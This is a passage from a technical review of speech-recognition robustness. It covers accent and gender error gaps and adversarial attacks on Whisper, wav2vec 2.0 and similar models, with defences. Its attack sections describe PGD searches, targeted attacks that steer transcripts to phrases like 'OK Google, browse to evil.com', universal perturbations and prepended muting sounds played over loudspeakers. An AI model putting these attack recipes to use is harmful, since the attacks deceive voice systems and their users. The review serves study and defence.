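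Each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, so one or two people who mumble can move an average. Most Canadian accents are close to general American, and the Canadian speakers came mainly from English-dominant regions, yet their WER was 2.8 points higher. If the accent isn't responsible for that gap, individual speakers and conversations can produce gaps of nearly three points, which is more than many of the differences in the table.

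Beck and colleagues argue that better average accuracy doesn't automatically make a recogniser fairer across accents. They compare Canary 1B v2, which has an average WER of 11.2% and a relative gap of "26%" between its best and worst accents, with the more accurate Parakeet v3, which has a gap of "48%". Their table gives gaps of 126% and 148%, because the worst accent has more than twice the WER of the best. The more accurate system still has the larger relative gap in this pair, but that pattern doesn't hold across all twelve systems. WER for the most accurate, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, ranges from 4.7% to 11.1% across accents, while the larger but less accurate Granite 8B ranges from 6.2% to 18.8%. In percentage points, the gap between accents mostly shrank as average accuracy improved.

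Four of these accents are also in GigaSpeechBench, which has ten hours of YouTube speech for each of six English accents. Two recognisers appear in both benchmarks, so comparing their results shows how much an accent's apparent difficulty depends on the recordings.

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, calls | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, YouTube | Whisper large v3, calls | Whisper large v3, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
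| Indian | 10.3 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Singaporean | 10.9 | 12.4 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| Chinese | 10.3 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| Scottish | 11.1 | 24.3 | 17.3 | 27.2 |

These are WERs in per cent. Qwen3-ASR's WER was only 0.8 points higher for Scottish speakers than for Indian speakers on the calls, but 17.3 points higher on YouTube. The YouTube speakers may have had stronger accents, noisier surroundings or more people talking over them. Tu and colleagues deliberately kept natural noise and some overlapping speech. They conclude that large gaps remain between standard and accented English, but their accent test includes no standard English, so it can't measure such a gap.

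How a tester splits long recordings can change the WER by more than many accents do. On the calls, Whisper large v3 averaged a WER of 15.0% when a program split the audio at pauses and 10.7% when people marked the splits by hand.

### The same words from many speakers

The identical phrases in the 2020 audit were a small, accidental version of parallel text, in which every speaker says the same sentences. Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026), in *CARB*, built a whole dataset this way. Its 138 speakers, from 54 countries, read out short answers to questions, and 98 of them read the same 222 answers in the test portion.

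Parallel text removes the first term from the sum above, the effect of different text, which can be large. In CARB, recognisers had WERs of 34% to 68% on single-word answers but 7% to 24% on full sentences, because a single word has no surrounding words to help identify it. A recogniser might have a WER of 40% on single words and 10% on sentences, whatever the speaker's accent. If single-word answers supply 5% of one group's words and 25% of another's, the groups' WERs will be 11.5% and 17.5%, a six-point gap that a tester could mistake for an effect of accent. Parallel text also gives every group the same rare names and the same rules for numbers and spelling.

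It doesn't control reading fluency or recording conditions, and CARB's speakers used their own equipment in their own rooms. The number of speakers also limits what the results can show about an accent, because 222 recordings by one person are evidence about only that person.

Three English tutors, from Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, rated each speaker's accent as native, light, medium or heavy. The WER was 1.4 to 2.3 times as high for heavy accents as for native ones, depending on the recogniser. Since the text was identical, this is better evidence that accents themselves cause errors than any comparison with LibriSpeech. The ratings are rough, though, because agreement between pairs of tutors ranged from only 0.40 to 0.66 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

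Al-Ali and colleagues also asked the tutors whether individual answers were acceptably pronounced. Among the accented answers that passed, Whisper still made at least one error in about 40%, and two wav2vec 2.0 models did so in 71% to 80%. They conclude that the bias comes purely from accent and not from mispronunciation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the WERs, because the tutors' judgments cover only two speakers and 402 recordings. Many of the answers were also single words, which recognisers often get wrong for native speakers too, and there is no comparison with how often native speakers' readings of the same answers had an error.

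A recogniser can achieve a low WER on accented speech without identifying the sounds correctly. Some answers in CARB are deliberately wrong, such as "spices" where the expected answer is "species". When Al-Ali and colleagues played the question before the answer, WERs generally fell, with some of the largest drops for medium and heavy accents. But the recognisers also became more likely to replace a wrong answer with the expected one. That would be useful for voice commands but harmful in software meant to check a speaker's pronunciation.

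### Women and men

To compare two groups of speakers, Shah and colleagues use the log WER ratio:

log WER ratio = log₂(WER for women / WER for men)

Zero means equal error rates, +1 means the women's rate is double the men's, and −1 means it is half. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetrical. Rates of 5% for women and 4% for men give +0.32, and swapping them gives −0.32, while the plain ratios would be 1.25 and 0.8. The formula works for any two groups. The average gap in the 2020 audit, 35% against 19%, gives +0.88.

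In the 2024 experiments on clean English audiobooks, DeepSpeech had the largest gap against women and HuBERT the smallest, while the large Whisper model was slightly worse for men. Noise lowered women's error rate relative to men's for English models, while room echo and higher pitch raised it. Phasing also raised it. An attack that reuses one signal on many recordings raised it for four of the seven models, most of all for Whisper.

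The Spanish models had larger gaps against women than the English models. Noise didn't reduce these gaps, and echo increased them much more than in English. The earlier explanation for why noise narrowed the gap in English, that it adds similar numbers of errors to both groups, evidently doesn't apply to Spanish. Noise must have added errors for women roughly in proportion to the existing gap.

In the final version of the benchmark, the gap between men and women reverses between corpora, so a recogniser can look biased against women on one corpus and against men on another. This can easily happen when a corpus has few speakers. Suppose 19 of the 20 men in LibriSpeech's clean test set have a WER of 2%, the other has 22%, and the women average 2.5%. If everyone reads the same amount, the men average 3% and the log WER ratio is −0.26. Without that one man, the ratio would be +0.32.

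A change in the ratio when the tester adds echo is stronger evidence than the ratio itself, because the comparison uses the same speakers and sentences with and without echo. The result still applies only to those speakers. To draw conclusions about women and men in general, a tester would need many more speakers and an estimate of how much the ratio varies between samples of speakers.

### Whether an accent belongs among the perturbations

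Listing accents with clipping and hiss wrongly suggests that accented speech, like a noisy recording, has a clean original that anyone would prefer. Someone from Glasgow isn't speaking a degraded version of American English. Speech Robust Bench leaves American speakers out of its accent set, which makes their speech the standard and everyone else's a departure from it. Whether an accent is "heavy" also depends on the listener, and CARB's three tutors all came from countries where most people speak English as a first language.

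The objection affects scoring. Normalised WER degradation uses division to adjust for damage to the recording, which is reasonable for noise. An accent doesn't damage the recording, so there is no damage to divide by. If the quality estimator rated an unfamiliar accent as poor audio, the division would understate the failure that the test is meant to find. The remedies also differ, because developers can clean up noise before recognition, but for accents they mainly need training data from more kinds of speakers.

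Accents are still worth testing beside corruptions, because in both cases the words stay the same and the recogniser should get them right. A benchmark with forty kinds of noise and no accents would favour a product that handles noise well for some speakers but works badly for others even in a quiet room. The sensible compromise is to keep accents in the benchmark but report a WER for each group of speakers, with no group as the baseline, and leave these results out of any average of damage scores. Speech Robust Bench instead includes accent in its overall average.

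Testing noise and accent together would also show whether they make each other worse. Shah and colleagues add noise only to audiobooks and talks, and they chose their accented recordings for being clean. CARB's parallel recordings would suit a combined test, because a tester could add the same café noise to the same sentence from every speaker. If noise raised the WER from 8% to 14% for native speakers and from 16% to 34% for those with heavy accents, the second increase would be 12 points larger than the first, and separate tests of noise and accent would miss that difference.

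## Attacks computed for one recording on one model

Unlike noise, digital effects and accents, which occur independently of the recogniser, an utterance-specific attack is a perturbation δ that an attacker computes to make one model mistranscribe one recording x. The attacker uses white-box access to the model to search for the δ that most increases its loss within a size limit ε.

### The budget and the search

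The limit, or budget, usually comes from a signal-to-noise ratio. At 30 dB,

ε = 10^(−30/20) × ‖x‖ ≈ 0.032 × ‖x‖

so the perturbation's norm can be about 3% of the speech's. At 35 dB it is 1.8%, and at 10 dB it is 32%. In the main text of Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues write this constraint the wrong way round, as a maximum SNR, which would allow a deafening perturbation and forbid a faint one. Their appendix bounds the norm correctly.

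The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made a standard test for neural networks in 2018. (In an untargeted attack it actually climbs, because the attacker wants a higher loss.) Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, write out a version with three operations per round:

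1. Gradient. The program transcribes x + δ, computes the loss, and works backwards through the network to get the gradient g, a list with one number for each audio sample.
2. Step. It moves δ a short distance α in the direction of g, to δ + α × g/‖g‖. Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps the length of the step independent of how steep the loss is.
3. Projection. If the new δ is longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε. Otherwise it leaves δ alone.

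For speech with a norm of 100, ε is 3.2 at 30 dB. If a step raises the norm of δ to 3.4, the projection multiplies every entry by 0.94. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues ran 300 rounds, with steps that started at 3% of ε and shrank towards 1%.

Some researchers limit the largest change to any one sample instead of the norm. The step then uses only the sign of each entry of g, and the projection clips every entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε].

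### Results for Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked 75 LibriSpeech utterances on every size of Whisper then available. They also attacked a transformer recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit, roughly the size of Whisper small and trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives WERs in per cent.

| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
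|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper base | 3.4 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 90.3 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper medium | 1.5 | 36.5 | 38.9 | 49.5 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

White noise needed 100 times the attack's amplitude to do about the same damage to Whisper large. White noise harmed Whisper small much less than it harmed the SpeechBrain model, but the attacks harmed the two about equally. Whisper's huge and varied training set seems to have helped against white noise but not against the attacks.

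Shah and colleagues ran PGD at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. The scores below are percentage points added to the WER.

| Model | Audiobooks | TED talks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 | 17.9 | 31.1 |
| HuBERT large | 50.0 | 13.9 | 32.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 58.0 | 24.0 | 41.0 |
| MMS, 1 billion parameters | 44.6 | 53.1 | 48.9 |
| Whisper large | 43.6 | 63.6 | 53.6 |
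| Whisper medium | 51.9 | 61.3 | 56.6 |
| Whisper base | 96.7 | 80.3 | 88.5 |

The averages combine very different results from the two datasets. The attack added about as many errors to Whisper large as to wav2vec 2.0 large on audiobooks, but more than three times as many on TED talks. Without an attack, wav2vec 2.0 large makes more errors on the talks than on the audiobooks, yet its total WER under attack was lower on the talks (34%) than on the audiobooks (47%). The other wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models show the same pattern, and all of these models were trained to transcribe on LibriSpeech. MMS, a multilingual recogniser from Meta that also uses CTC, wasn't trained on LibriSpeech transcripts and shows the opposite pattern. The cause is unclear, so the average is a poor basis for ranking these models.

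In these results, the plain wav2vec 2.0 large model did better than HuBERT on audiobooks and about as well on average. This weakens an earlier explanation from Shah and colleagues, who suggested in 2024 that HuBERT's use of discrete sound units might protect it against specific attacks.

### Attacks and noise of equal strength

The white-noise and attack columns in Speech Robust Bench can't be compared directly because the noise scores are normalised and cover 30 to 0 dB, while the attack scores are in percentage points and cover 40 to 10 dB. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues used the same SNR targets for white noise and attacks, on 918 LibriSpeech utterances. The table shows the points added to the WER of WavLM, a Microsoft speech model with a CTC output.

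| SNR | PGD on the CTC loss | PGD on internal features | Babble | One competing speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 84 | 94 | 72 | 100 |
| 10 dB | 46 | 83 | 11 | 46 |
| 20 dB | 20 | 47 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 dB | 8 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 dB | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At 0 dB, an ordinary competing speaker did more harm than either attack. The attacks had their clearest advantage at 20 and 30 dB, where babble had almost no effect. The noise figures may be unreliable, because Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues report the same ones for wav2vec 2.0, which suggests a copying error. They also tested Gaussian noise, which never added more than 4 points. But they set only a maximum for its strength, and the results at 0 and 10 dB are identical, so it was probably weaker than the attacks at those levels.

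Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) provide a second comparison, on 1,000 utterances, in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They scaled each recording to a peak of 1 and limited how much any sample could change. With a limit of 0.001, PGD raised the WER of Whisper base from 5.3% to 38.5%, while uniform random noise left it at 5.2%. An attack that pushes every sample to the limit is up to 4.8 dB stronger than uniform noise with the same limit. That can't explain the difference, because noise with a limit of 0.02, which is 26 dB stronger than noise with a limit of 0.001, raised the WER only to 6.1%.

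The wav2vec 2.0 base model was more robust than Whisper base. Its WER under PGD was 10.1% with a limit of 0.001 and 34.1% with a limit of 0.02, compared with 95.5% for Whisper base at the larger limit. One likely reason is that Whisper is an encoder-decoder, in which one error caused by the attack can lead to others.

### Aiming for a chosen sentence

In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that small changes to a waveform could steer a neural recogniser to a sentence of the attacker's choice. Olivier and Raj used a modified form of their objective for Whisper. With t as the attacker's sentence, it is

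minimise L(x + δ, t) + c × ‖δ‖² with no sample changed by more than ε

The first term pulls the output towards t, and the second keeps the perturbation small. Whenever the attack succeeds, the program lowers ε and continues searching for a quieter perturbation.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because every token has to match the target. If an attack had a 90% chance of getting each of ten tokens right, independently, it would produce the whole sentence only 35% of the time. Olivier and Raj found the first token especially hard to change and doubled its weight in the loss. A targeted attack on Whisper medium took about 25 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 2 minutes for an untargeted one.

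Olivier and Raj tried to turn 17 LibriSpeech utterances into "OK Google, browse to evil.com". This worked for all 17 on the SpeechBrain model, 14 on Whisper large and 9 on Whisper small. With so few utterances, the difference between the two Whisper models could be chance. Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only if its signal-to-noise ratio was above 30 dB, but the average for Whisper large was 26.6 dB, so some of its 14 successes must have used louder perturbations than that limit allows.

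A single-label target is much easier to reach. Multilingual Whisper models identify the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj attacked that step in Whisper medium at 45 dB, with only 30 rounds of PGD. The WER rose above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data.

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of reference results from a software package for testing models against attacks, includes target transcripts that change only a few key words, such as "good" to "bad". These changes would barely affect WER, so the evaluation scores whether the new transcript contradicts the original sentence. For Deep Speech 2, an older recogniser, 53% of transcripts contradicted the original at 40 dB and 98% at 20 dB, compared with 5% without an attack.

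### Limits based on hearing

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* that the norm of a perturbation correlates poorly with how audible it is. They list work by Yao Qin and colleagues (2019) among the studies that used a model of hearing instead. These models rely on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency and time. For example, a vowel can cover a faint tone near one of its resonances, though the same tone would be obvious in a pause.

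A hearing-based limit therefore sets a separate threshold for each short frame and frequency band. One way to apply it is to penalise whatever exceeds the threshold:

minimise L(x + δ, t) + λ × Σ max(0, power of δ − masking threshold)

The sum covers all frames and bands, and λ sets the weight given to concealment. The attacker can use a lot of energy where the speech masks it and almost none in the gaps, so a perturbation with a lower SNR may be harder to hear than one with a higher SNR.

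Armory ran an attack called "Imperceptible ASR" on 320 recordings. The error rates were 63%, 20% and 11% with 100, 200 and 400 steps in the first stage of the search. The rates fall as the attack runs longer, so Armory presumably measured them against the attacker's phrase. That would mean the longest search made the model transcribe most of the phrase's words correctly.

*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) tested attacks played through the air. A larger λ made them less noticeable, but the number of steps grew exponentially with λ. People still heard the attacks as noise, and the experiment never produced an imperceptible one. A claim that people can't hear a perturbation therefore needs a listening test, even if the SNR or the masking model suggests they can't.

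### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Armory's results for Deep Speech 2 show that PGD can fall far short of the worst case. The table gives WERs in per cent for 100 recordings, all measured against the correct transcript. Without an attack, the WER was 10% to 11%.

| SNR | Untargeted PGD | PGD towards a random phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 33 | 88 |
| 30 dB | 46 | 102 |
| 20 dB | 46 | 103 |

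The targeted attack caused more than twice as many errors as the untargeted attack with the same budget. The perturbations it used were also available to the untargeted search, which failed to find them.

The loss function probably explains part of this. It sums the negative log probability of each correct word, so an attack can raise it greatly by making a single word very improbable. Lowering one word's probability to e^−50 adds 50 to the loss but causes only one error, while lowering ten words to a probability of 0.1 each adds only 23 but could cause ten errors. An attack aimed at an unrelated sentence, by contrast, has to change nearly every word.

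The WavLM results fit this explanation. Pushing the model's internal features away from their clean values, without using the transcript, added 47 points at 20 dB, while maximising the CTC loss added 20. CTC models such as wav2vec 2.0 may therefore appear resistant partly because the attack objective doesn't suit them.

Speech Robust Bench may understate the worst case too. Its attack added 43.6 points to the WER of Whisper large on audiobooks, averaged over 40 to 10 dB. Olivier and Raj's attack added 43.7 points at 35 dB alone. A larger budget can't reduce the true worst case, so the benchmark's search was probably weaker, though the model version and recordings also differ. Speech Robust Bench doesn't report the number of PGD steps, so this is hard to check.

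Xie and colleagues developed an attack that uses only the start of an utterance. From that, a language model predicts the coming words and a trained network produces a perturbation for the next three seconds. At 20 dB, the attack raised the WER of a large wav2vec 2.0 model from 2.1% to 35.6%. This was a larger increase than their PGD attack caused, although PGD used the whole recording and its correct transcript.

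White-box results are an upper bound on what attackers can do only if the search found the worst perturbation, though *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes them as one. A successful attack limits the reliability that anyone can promise. After Olivier and Raj's test, nobody could guarantee that Whisper large would keep its WER on those 75 utterances below 45% for every perturbation at 35 dB.

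The test doesn't estimate how often such audio occurs. The results of Prescott and colleagues illustrate that random noise is very unlikely to have the same effect, so the frequency depends on people and their motives. An attacker needs the model, the recording and enough time to compute the perturbation before anyone transcribes the recording. Whisper's parameters are public, and somebody who wants to get a hateful video past an automatic filter can alter the file before uploading it. The same method wouldn't work on a live conversation, because the words would be spoken before the computation finished. Commercial services rarely publish their models, so an attacker would have to compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the service's model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) tests a defence against this threat.

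### What defences recover

Adversarial training includes attacks in the training data. In the usual formulation, which *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) applies to spoken Arabic letters, the developer chooses the parameters θ to

minimise the average over recordings of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The program approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). This requires a new search for every model update, so training takes several times as long.

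Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, tested four kinds of adversarial training on Whisper small. PGD attacks computed on the original model gave it a WER of 61.1% and gave the retrained models 8.1% to 9.8%. On clean speech, retraining raised the WER from 4.8% to between 5.7% and 5.9%. The attack results don't measure the retrained models' white-box robustness, because an attacker with a retrained model's gradients could search for that model's weaknesses.

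The gain also depended on the type of attack. Liao and colleagues built an attack that alters a description of the speech sounds and then regenerates the audio, instead of adding a small signal to the waveform. Under this attack, the retrained models still had WERs of 67% to 71%, compared with 75% for the original model.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the recording before transcription, which can mask a finely tuned perturbation. Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper base, which tolerates some noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the WER under attack at 40 dB fell from 80.4% to 21.4%, but the WER on clean speech rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. Stronger noise raised both WERs, to 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech. A defence that Armory tested on Deep Speech 2 didn't help against untargeted PGD. The WER at 30 dB was 50% with the defence and 46% without it.

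Prescott and colleagues passed recordings through neural codecs, networks that compress audio by replacing each piece of its internal description with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. This can discard the details an attack depends on. When PGD could change each sample by at most 0.001, Whisper base had a WER of 38.5% without compression, 19.6% with MP3 compression, and 8.9% to 11.1% across three neural codecs.

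That attack was computed without accounting for the codec. Including it is difficult because a tiny change to the audio usually leaves the nearest codebook entry the same, so the gradient through the codec is zero almost everywhere. A standard workaround is to compute the gradient as if the codec passed its input through unchanged. With this method and a limit of 0.005, the WER was still only about 7%, compared with 76.8% under PGD with no codec.

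Prescott and colleagues then replaced the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of entries, only during the search, to get a usable gradient. This attack raised the WER substantially when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, and it removed most of the advantage of the moderate settings that had seemed best. The earlier 7% was mostly the result of searching with a misleading gradient.

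## Attacks that reuse one perturbation on many recordings

An utterance-agnostic, or universal, attack uses one signal that the attacker computes in advance from recordings they already have, then reuses on speech they have never heard. It can therefore work on a live conversation, where an attack computed for a specific utterance would come too late.

### Building one signal from many recordings

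Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, adapted a method from image recognition to Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. They took 5,000 recordings from Common Voice and looked for a single signal of 150,000 samples, about nine seconds, that would spoil as many transcripts as possible. They cut the signal to fit shorter recordings and padded it with silence for longer ones. The search is a loop:

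1. Start with a silent signal v.
2. Add v to the next recording and transcribe the result. If the transcript is already bad enough, move on to another recording.
3. Otherwise, use the gradient to find a small extra signal r that spoils this recording too.
4. Add r to v, and clip every sample of v to the limit ε.
5. After going through all the recordings, try v on a separate validation set. Stop if it spoils the desired share of them, and otherwise repeat from step 2.

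An attack succeeds on a recording if it raises the character error rate above 0.5, measured against the model's own transcript of the clean recording. "Turn the lights off" has 19 characters, including spaces, so the attack must cause at least 10 character edits. Changing "off" to "on" takes only two edits, so the attack would count as a failure even though it reverses the command.

A signal computed this way could fit peculiarities of the 5,000 recordings, so it should be tested on recordings that the search didn't use.

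| Largest change to any sample (16-bit scale) | Peak of the signal relative to the speech | Success on the 5,000 recordings (%) | Success on unseen recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.8 | 72.5 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 90.6 | 88.2 |

The two success rates never differ by more than three points, so the perturbation exploits something about DeepSpeech and not just about the recordings used to find it. The unseen recordings are Common Voice's validation set. If that set was also used to decide when to stop the search, the test wasn't completely blind, though that single decision can't have raised the success rate much. It's also unclear how many recordings the attacker needs, because Neekhara and colleagues report 80.47% success after a search on only 1,000 recordings, and their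 table gives exactly the same figure for 5,000.

Uniform random noise with the same limit did far less harm. The attack's success rate for the quietest signal is 65% in the paper's text but 56% in its table, and both are well above the rate for noise.

The decibel figures compare peaks, which makes the perturbation look quieter than it is. Speech reaches high peaks only occasionally, while a perturbation that uses its full allowed amplitude is close to its peak nearly all the time. The figures imply that the speech peaked at about 12,400 on average. If its typical amplitude was 3,000, a perturbation that changed every sample by 300 would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, rather than the 32 dB obtained from peaks.

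### What different utterances have in common

One perturbation can harm many recordings, but harms each less than a tailored one would, because the gradients of the loss are only partly alike across recordings. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on recording i, a small perturbation δ raises that loss by about gᵢ · δ. An attack on that recording alone points δ along gᵢ, which raises the loss by about ε × ‖gᵢ‖, where ε is the length of δ. A universal attack must use the same δ for every recording. It raises the average loss most when δ points along the mean gradient ḡ, and the average increase is then about ε × ‖ḡ‖. This is smaller because the parts of the gradients that differ between recordings mostly cancel in the mean, leaving mainly the part they share.

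Suppose the loss gradient for each recording has length 1 and any two gradients are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.01. The mean of thousands of them then has a length of about 0.1. A universal perturbation along this mean raises the loss a tenth as much as one of the same size made for a single recording, and would need to be 20 dB stronger to match it. But white noise typically has only 1/400 of its length along any given direction in a ten-second recording, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Even a very slight similarity between the gradients therefore makes a universal perturbation much more harmful than noise.

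The cosine of 0.01 is only an illustration, and real recognisers aren't linear. Neekhara and colleagues give a similar geometric explanation, in which the boundaries between one transcript and another lie in related directions for different recordings. Their comparison with random noise supports this explanation but doesn't measure the angles between those directions.

### The cost in Speech Robust Bench

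Shah and colleagues used this method for the utterance-agnostic test in Speech Robust Bench. For audiobooks, they computed one signal for each model on 500 recordings from LibriSpeech's development set and added it to the clean test set. Their published pseudocode reverses the character-error check, so the search would never start if implemented as written. Averaged over the four severity levels and both datasets, utterance-agnostic attacks added about 3 to 17 points to the WER of nine English models, while utterance-specific attacks added 31 to 88.

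The table shows the points added for some of these models and for SpeechT5, which is outside that group.

| Model | Audiobooks, universal | Audiobooks, specific | TED talks, universal | TED talks, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 29.0 | 44.3 | 4.2 | 17.9 |
| MMS, 1 billion parameters | 6.2 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 53.1 |
| Whisper large | 3.4 | 43.6 | 9.0 | 63.6 |
| Whisper medium | 1.7 | 51.9 | 5.7 | 61.3 |
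| Whisper small | 8.3 | 71.1 | 2.2 | 69.8 |
| SpeechT5 | 52.4 | 106.4 | 31.8 | 90.6 |

Using one perturbation for many recordings weakens the attack much more on some models than on others. On audiobooks, the universal attack hurt wav2vec 2.0 large about two thirds as much as the specific attack did, and Whisper medium about a thirtieth as much. A version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on more varied recordings lost 45.8 points to the universal attack on audiobooks, more than the plain large model lost to the specific attack.

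These results also contradict the first version of the benchmark, in which Whisper large was about equally susceptible to both kinds of attack. On audiobooks, the specific attack now did about thirteen times as much harm to it as the other kind did.

Some of the gap between the two attacks may come from how Shah and colleagues limited them. The specific search limits the norm of the perturbation, while the universal search limits its largest sample, and the tester then rescales the finished perturbation to the chosen signal-to-noise ratio. For speech with a typical amplitude of 3,000 and a peak of 12,000, the universal search at a nominal 40 dB may change each sample by up to 120. If it changes every sample by that much, the actual ratio is 28 dB, and the tester has to shrink the perturbation to a quarter of its size before the test. The attacker has then optimised a louder perturbation than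 the model receives, and it may not be the most effective one at the lower level.

The scores also have no random-noise baseline at the same four levels. At 10 dB, the hardest level, any added sound might cause a few recognition errors. Whisper medium's 1.7 points could therefore mean that the search found a perturbation barely more effective than random noise.

### Louder than the speech

One way to make a universal attack work on Whisper is to make it louder. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) used 500 LibriSpeech recordings to compute a single perturbation to defeat both speech recognition and speaker recognition. It raised the character error rate of Whisper small to at least 0.5 on all 150 test recordings. Its signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so the perturbation had about five times the power of the speech. Two earlier universal attacks in the same comparison were even louder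 relative to the speech, at −10 and −22 dB.

The added sound has more than twice the amplitude of the voice, so it is hard to believe Sun and colleagues' description of the result as imperceptible. A program that predicts listeners' ratings gave the audio 1.6 out of 5. Their penalty for exceeding the threshold of hearing improved the ratio by less than 0.1 dB. They don't compare the attack with ordinary noise of the same strength. In Olivier and Raj's tests, white noise at 0 dB gave Whisper small a WER of 52%, so much of the attack's damage may come from loudness alone.

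*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to protect phone calls from automated surveillance. Loud noise is a particular problem here because the person at the other end still has to follow the conversation. The program encodes each recording as a compact description, adds the same change to every description, and rebuilds the audio. This gave significantly better audio quality than earlier universal attacks. Although the change to the description is always the same, its effect on the waveform depends on the recording.

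### A short sound before the speech

Whisper is much easier to attack with a sound placed before the speech. The model stops transcribing when it produces an end-of-text token. If a sound makes Whisper produce that token first, the transcript is empty, whatever the person says next.

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed one such sound for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. Each sound lasts 0.64 seconds and peaks at 2% of full scale. They used gradient descent to make the end-of-text token as likely as possible across LibriSpeech's harder development recordings, then placed the sound before 2,939 recordings from the corresponding test set. Depending on the model, 97.8% to 99.7% of these recordings then produced an empty transcript. A random sound of the same length had no effect. Computing a sound took between half an hour and about eight hours on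 a data-centre GPU.

The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For Whisper medium, recordings that the attack failed to silence had transcripts averaging 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 words for the others. Even in these recordings, the attack removed many of the words and rarely replaced them with different ones.

Without further adjustment, the sounds also silenced at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, television and volunteers reading sentences. They were less reliable when Whisper was translating instead of transcribing. The sound for the medium model silenced only 10.5% of French recordings in that mode.

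In Speech Robust Bench, a universal attack signal worsened Whisper medium's score on audiobooks by only 1.7 points, but another attack, a quiet sound lasting less than a second, makes the model return an empty transcript almost every time. The recordings and the attackers' aims differ, but the gap is far too large for the recordings to explain. A low score on the benchmark's utterance-agnostic test shows resistance to one way of building and placing a reusable signal, so buyers can't assume the model resists reusable signals in general.

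### Newer models and real loudspeakers

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) extended the prepended-sound attack to 13 models, including Whisper large v3, its faster "turbo" version and Meta's Omnilingual ASR. Besides emptying or garbling the transcript, they tried to insert a phrase at the start ("Give me a wrong answer") and to replace the whole transcript with "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They computed the sounds on LibriSpeech's development recordings and tested them on its test recordings.

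| Models | Phrase inserted (%) | WER of the remaining text (%) | Whole transcript replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (three models) | 94–100 | 1–4 | – |
| Omnilingual ASR with CTC (two) | 100 | 2–4 | – |
| Omnilingual ASR with a language-model decoder (two) | 100 | 2 | 91–92 |
| Whisper, tiny to medium (four) | 92–100 | 10–16 | 95–100 |
| Whisper large v3 and turbo | 93–98 | 19–21 | 84–96 |

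The dashes mark combinations with no published result. Liu and colleagues explain that in a CTC model, a short sound mainly affects the text at its own position, so it can easily insert a phrase but not easily erase later words. In an encoder-decoder model, the sound also affects later text, and an early end-of-text token removes the rest. This also fits the higher error rates in Whisper's remaining text, since a sound that inserts a phrase can disturb what follows it.

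When Liu and colleagues aimed only to cause errors, the WER was 151% to 181% for the two Omnilingual encoder-decoders and between 99.7% and 103.4% for every Whisper model. An empty transcript scores 100%, so these sounds may also have made Whisper output nothing. The Omnilingual scores are so far above 100% that inserted text must account for much of the error.

The researchers then played the sounds through a loudspeaker. To prepare for this, they had computed the sounds with simulated echo, filtering, noise and random pauses, and kept them similar to a phone notification or a car horn. The intended phrases appeared in the transcript in 91.5% of trials on average, and whole transcripts changed as intended in 89.5%. Success fell to between 73% and 83% in a car travelling at 40 to 50 miles an hour. With five people talking freely, the attacks on Whisper base had consistently high success rates,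 although the researchers had used none of those people's voices to compute the sounds.

The loudspeaker indoors was only 10 or 20 centimetres from the laptop. The trials with recorded speech used just two recordings indoors and one in the car, repeated many times. They are good evidence that the sounds survive playback, but weak evidence that the sounds work on any sentence. The digital tests and the trials with live speakers are better evidence of that. Listeners rated the sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

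### Whether a prepended sound counts as a perturbation

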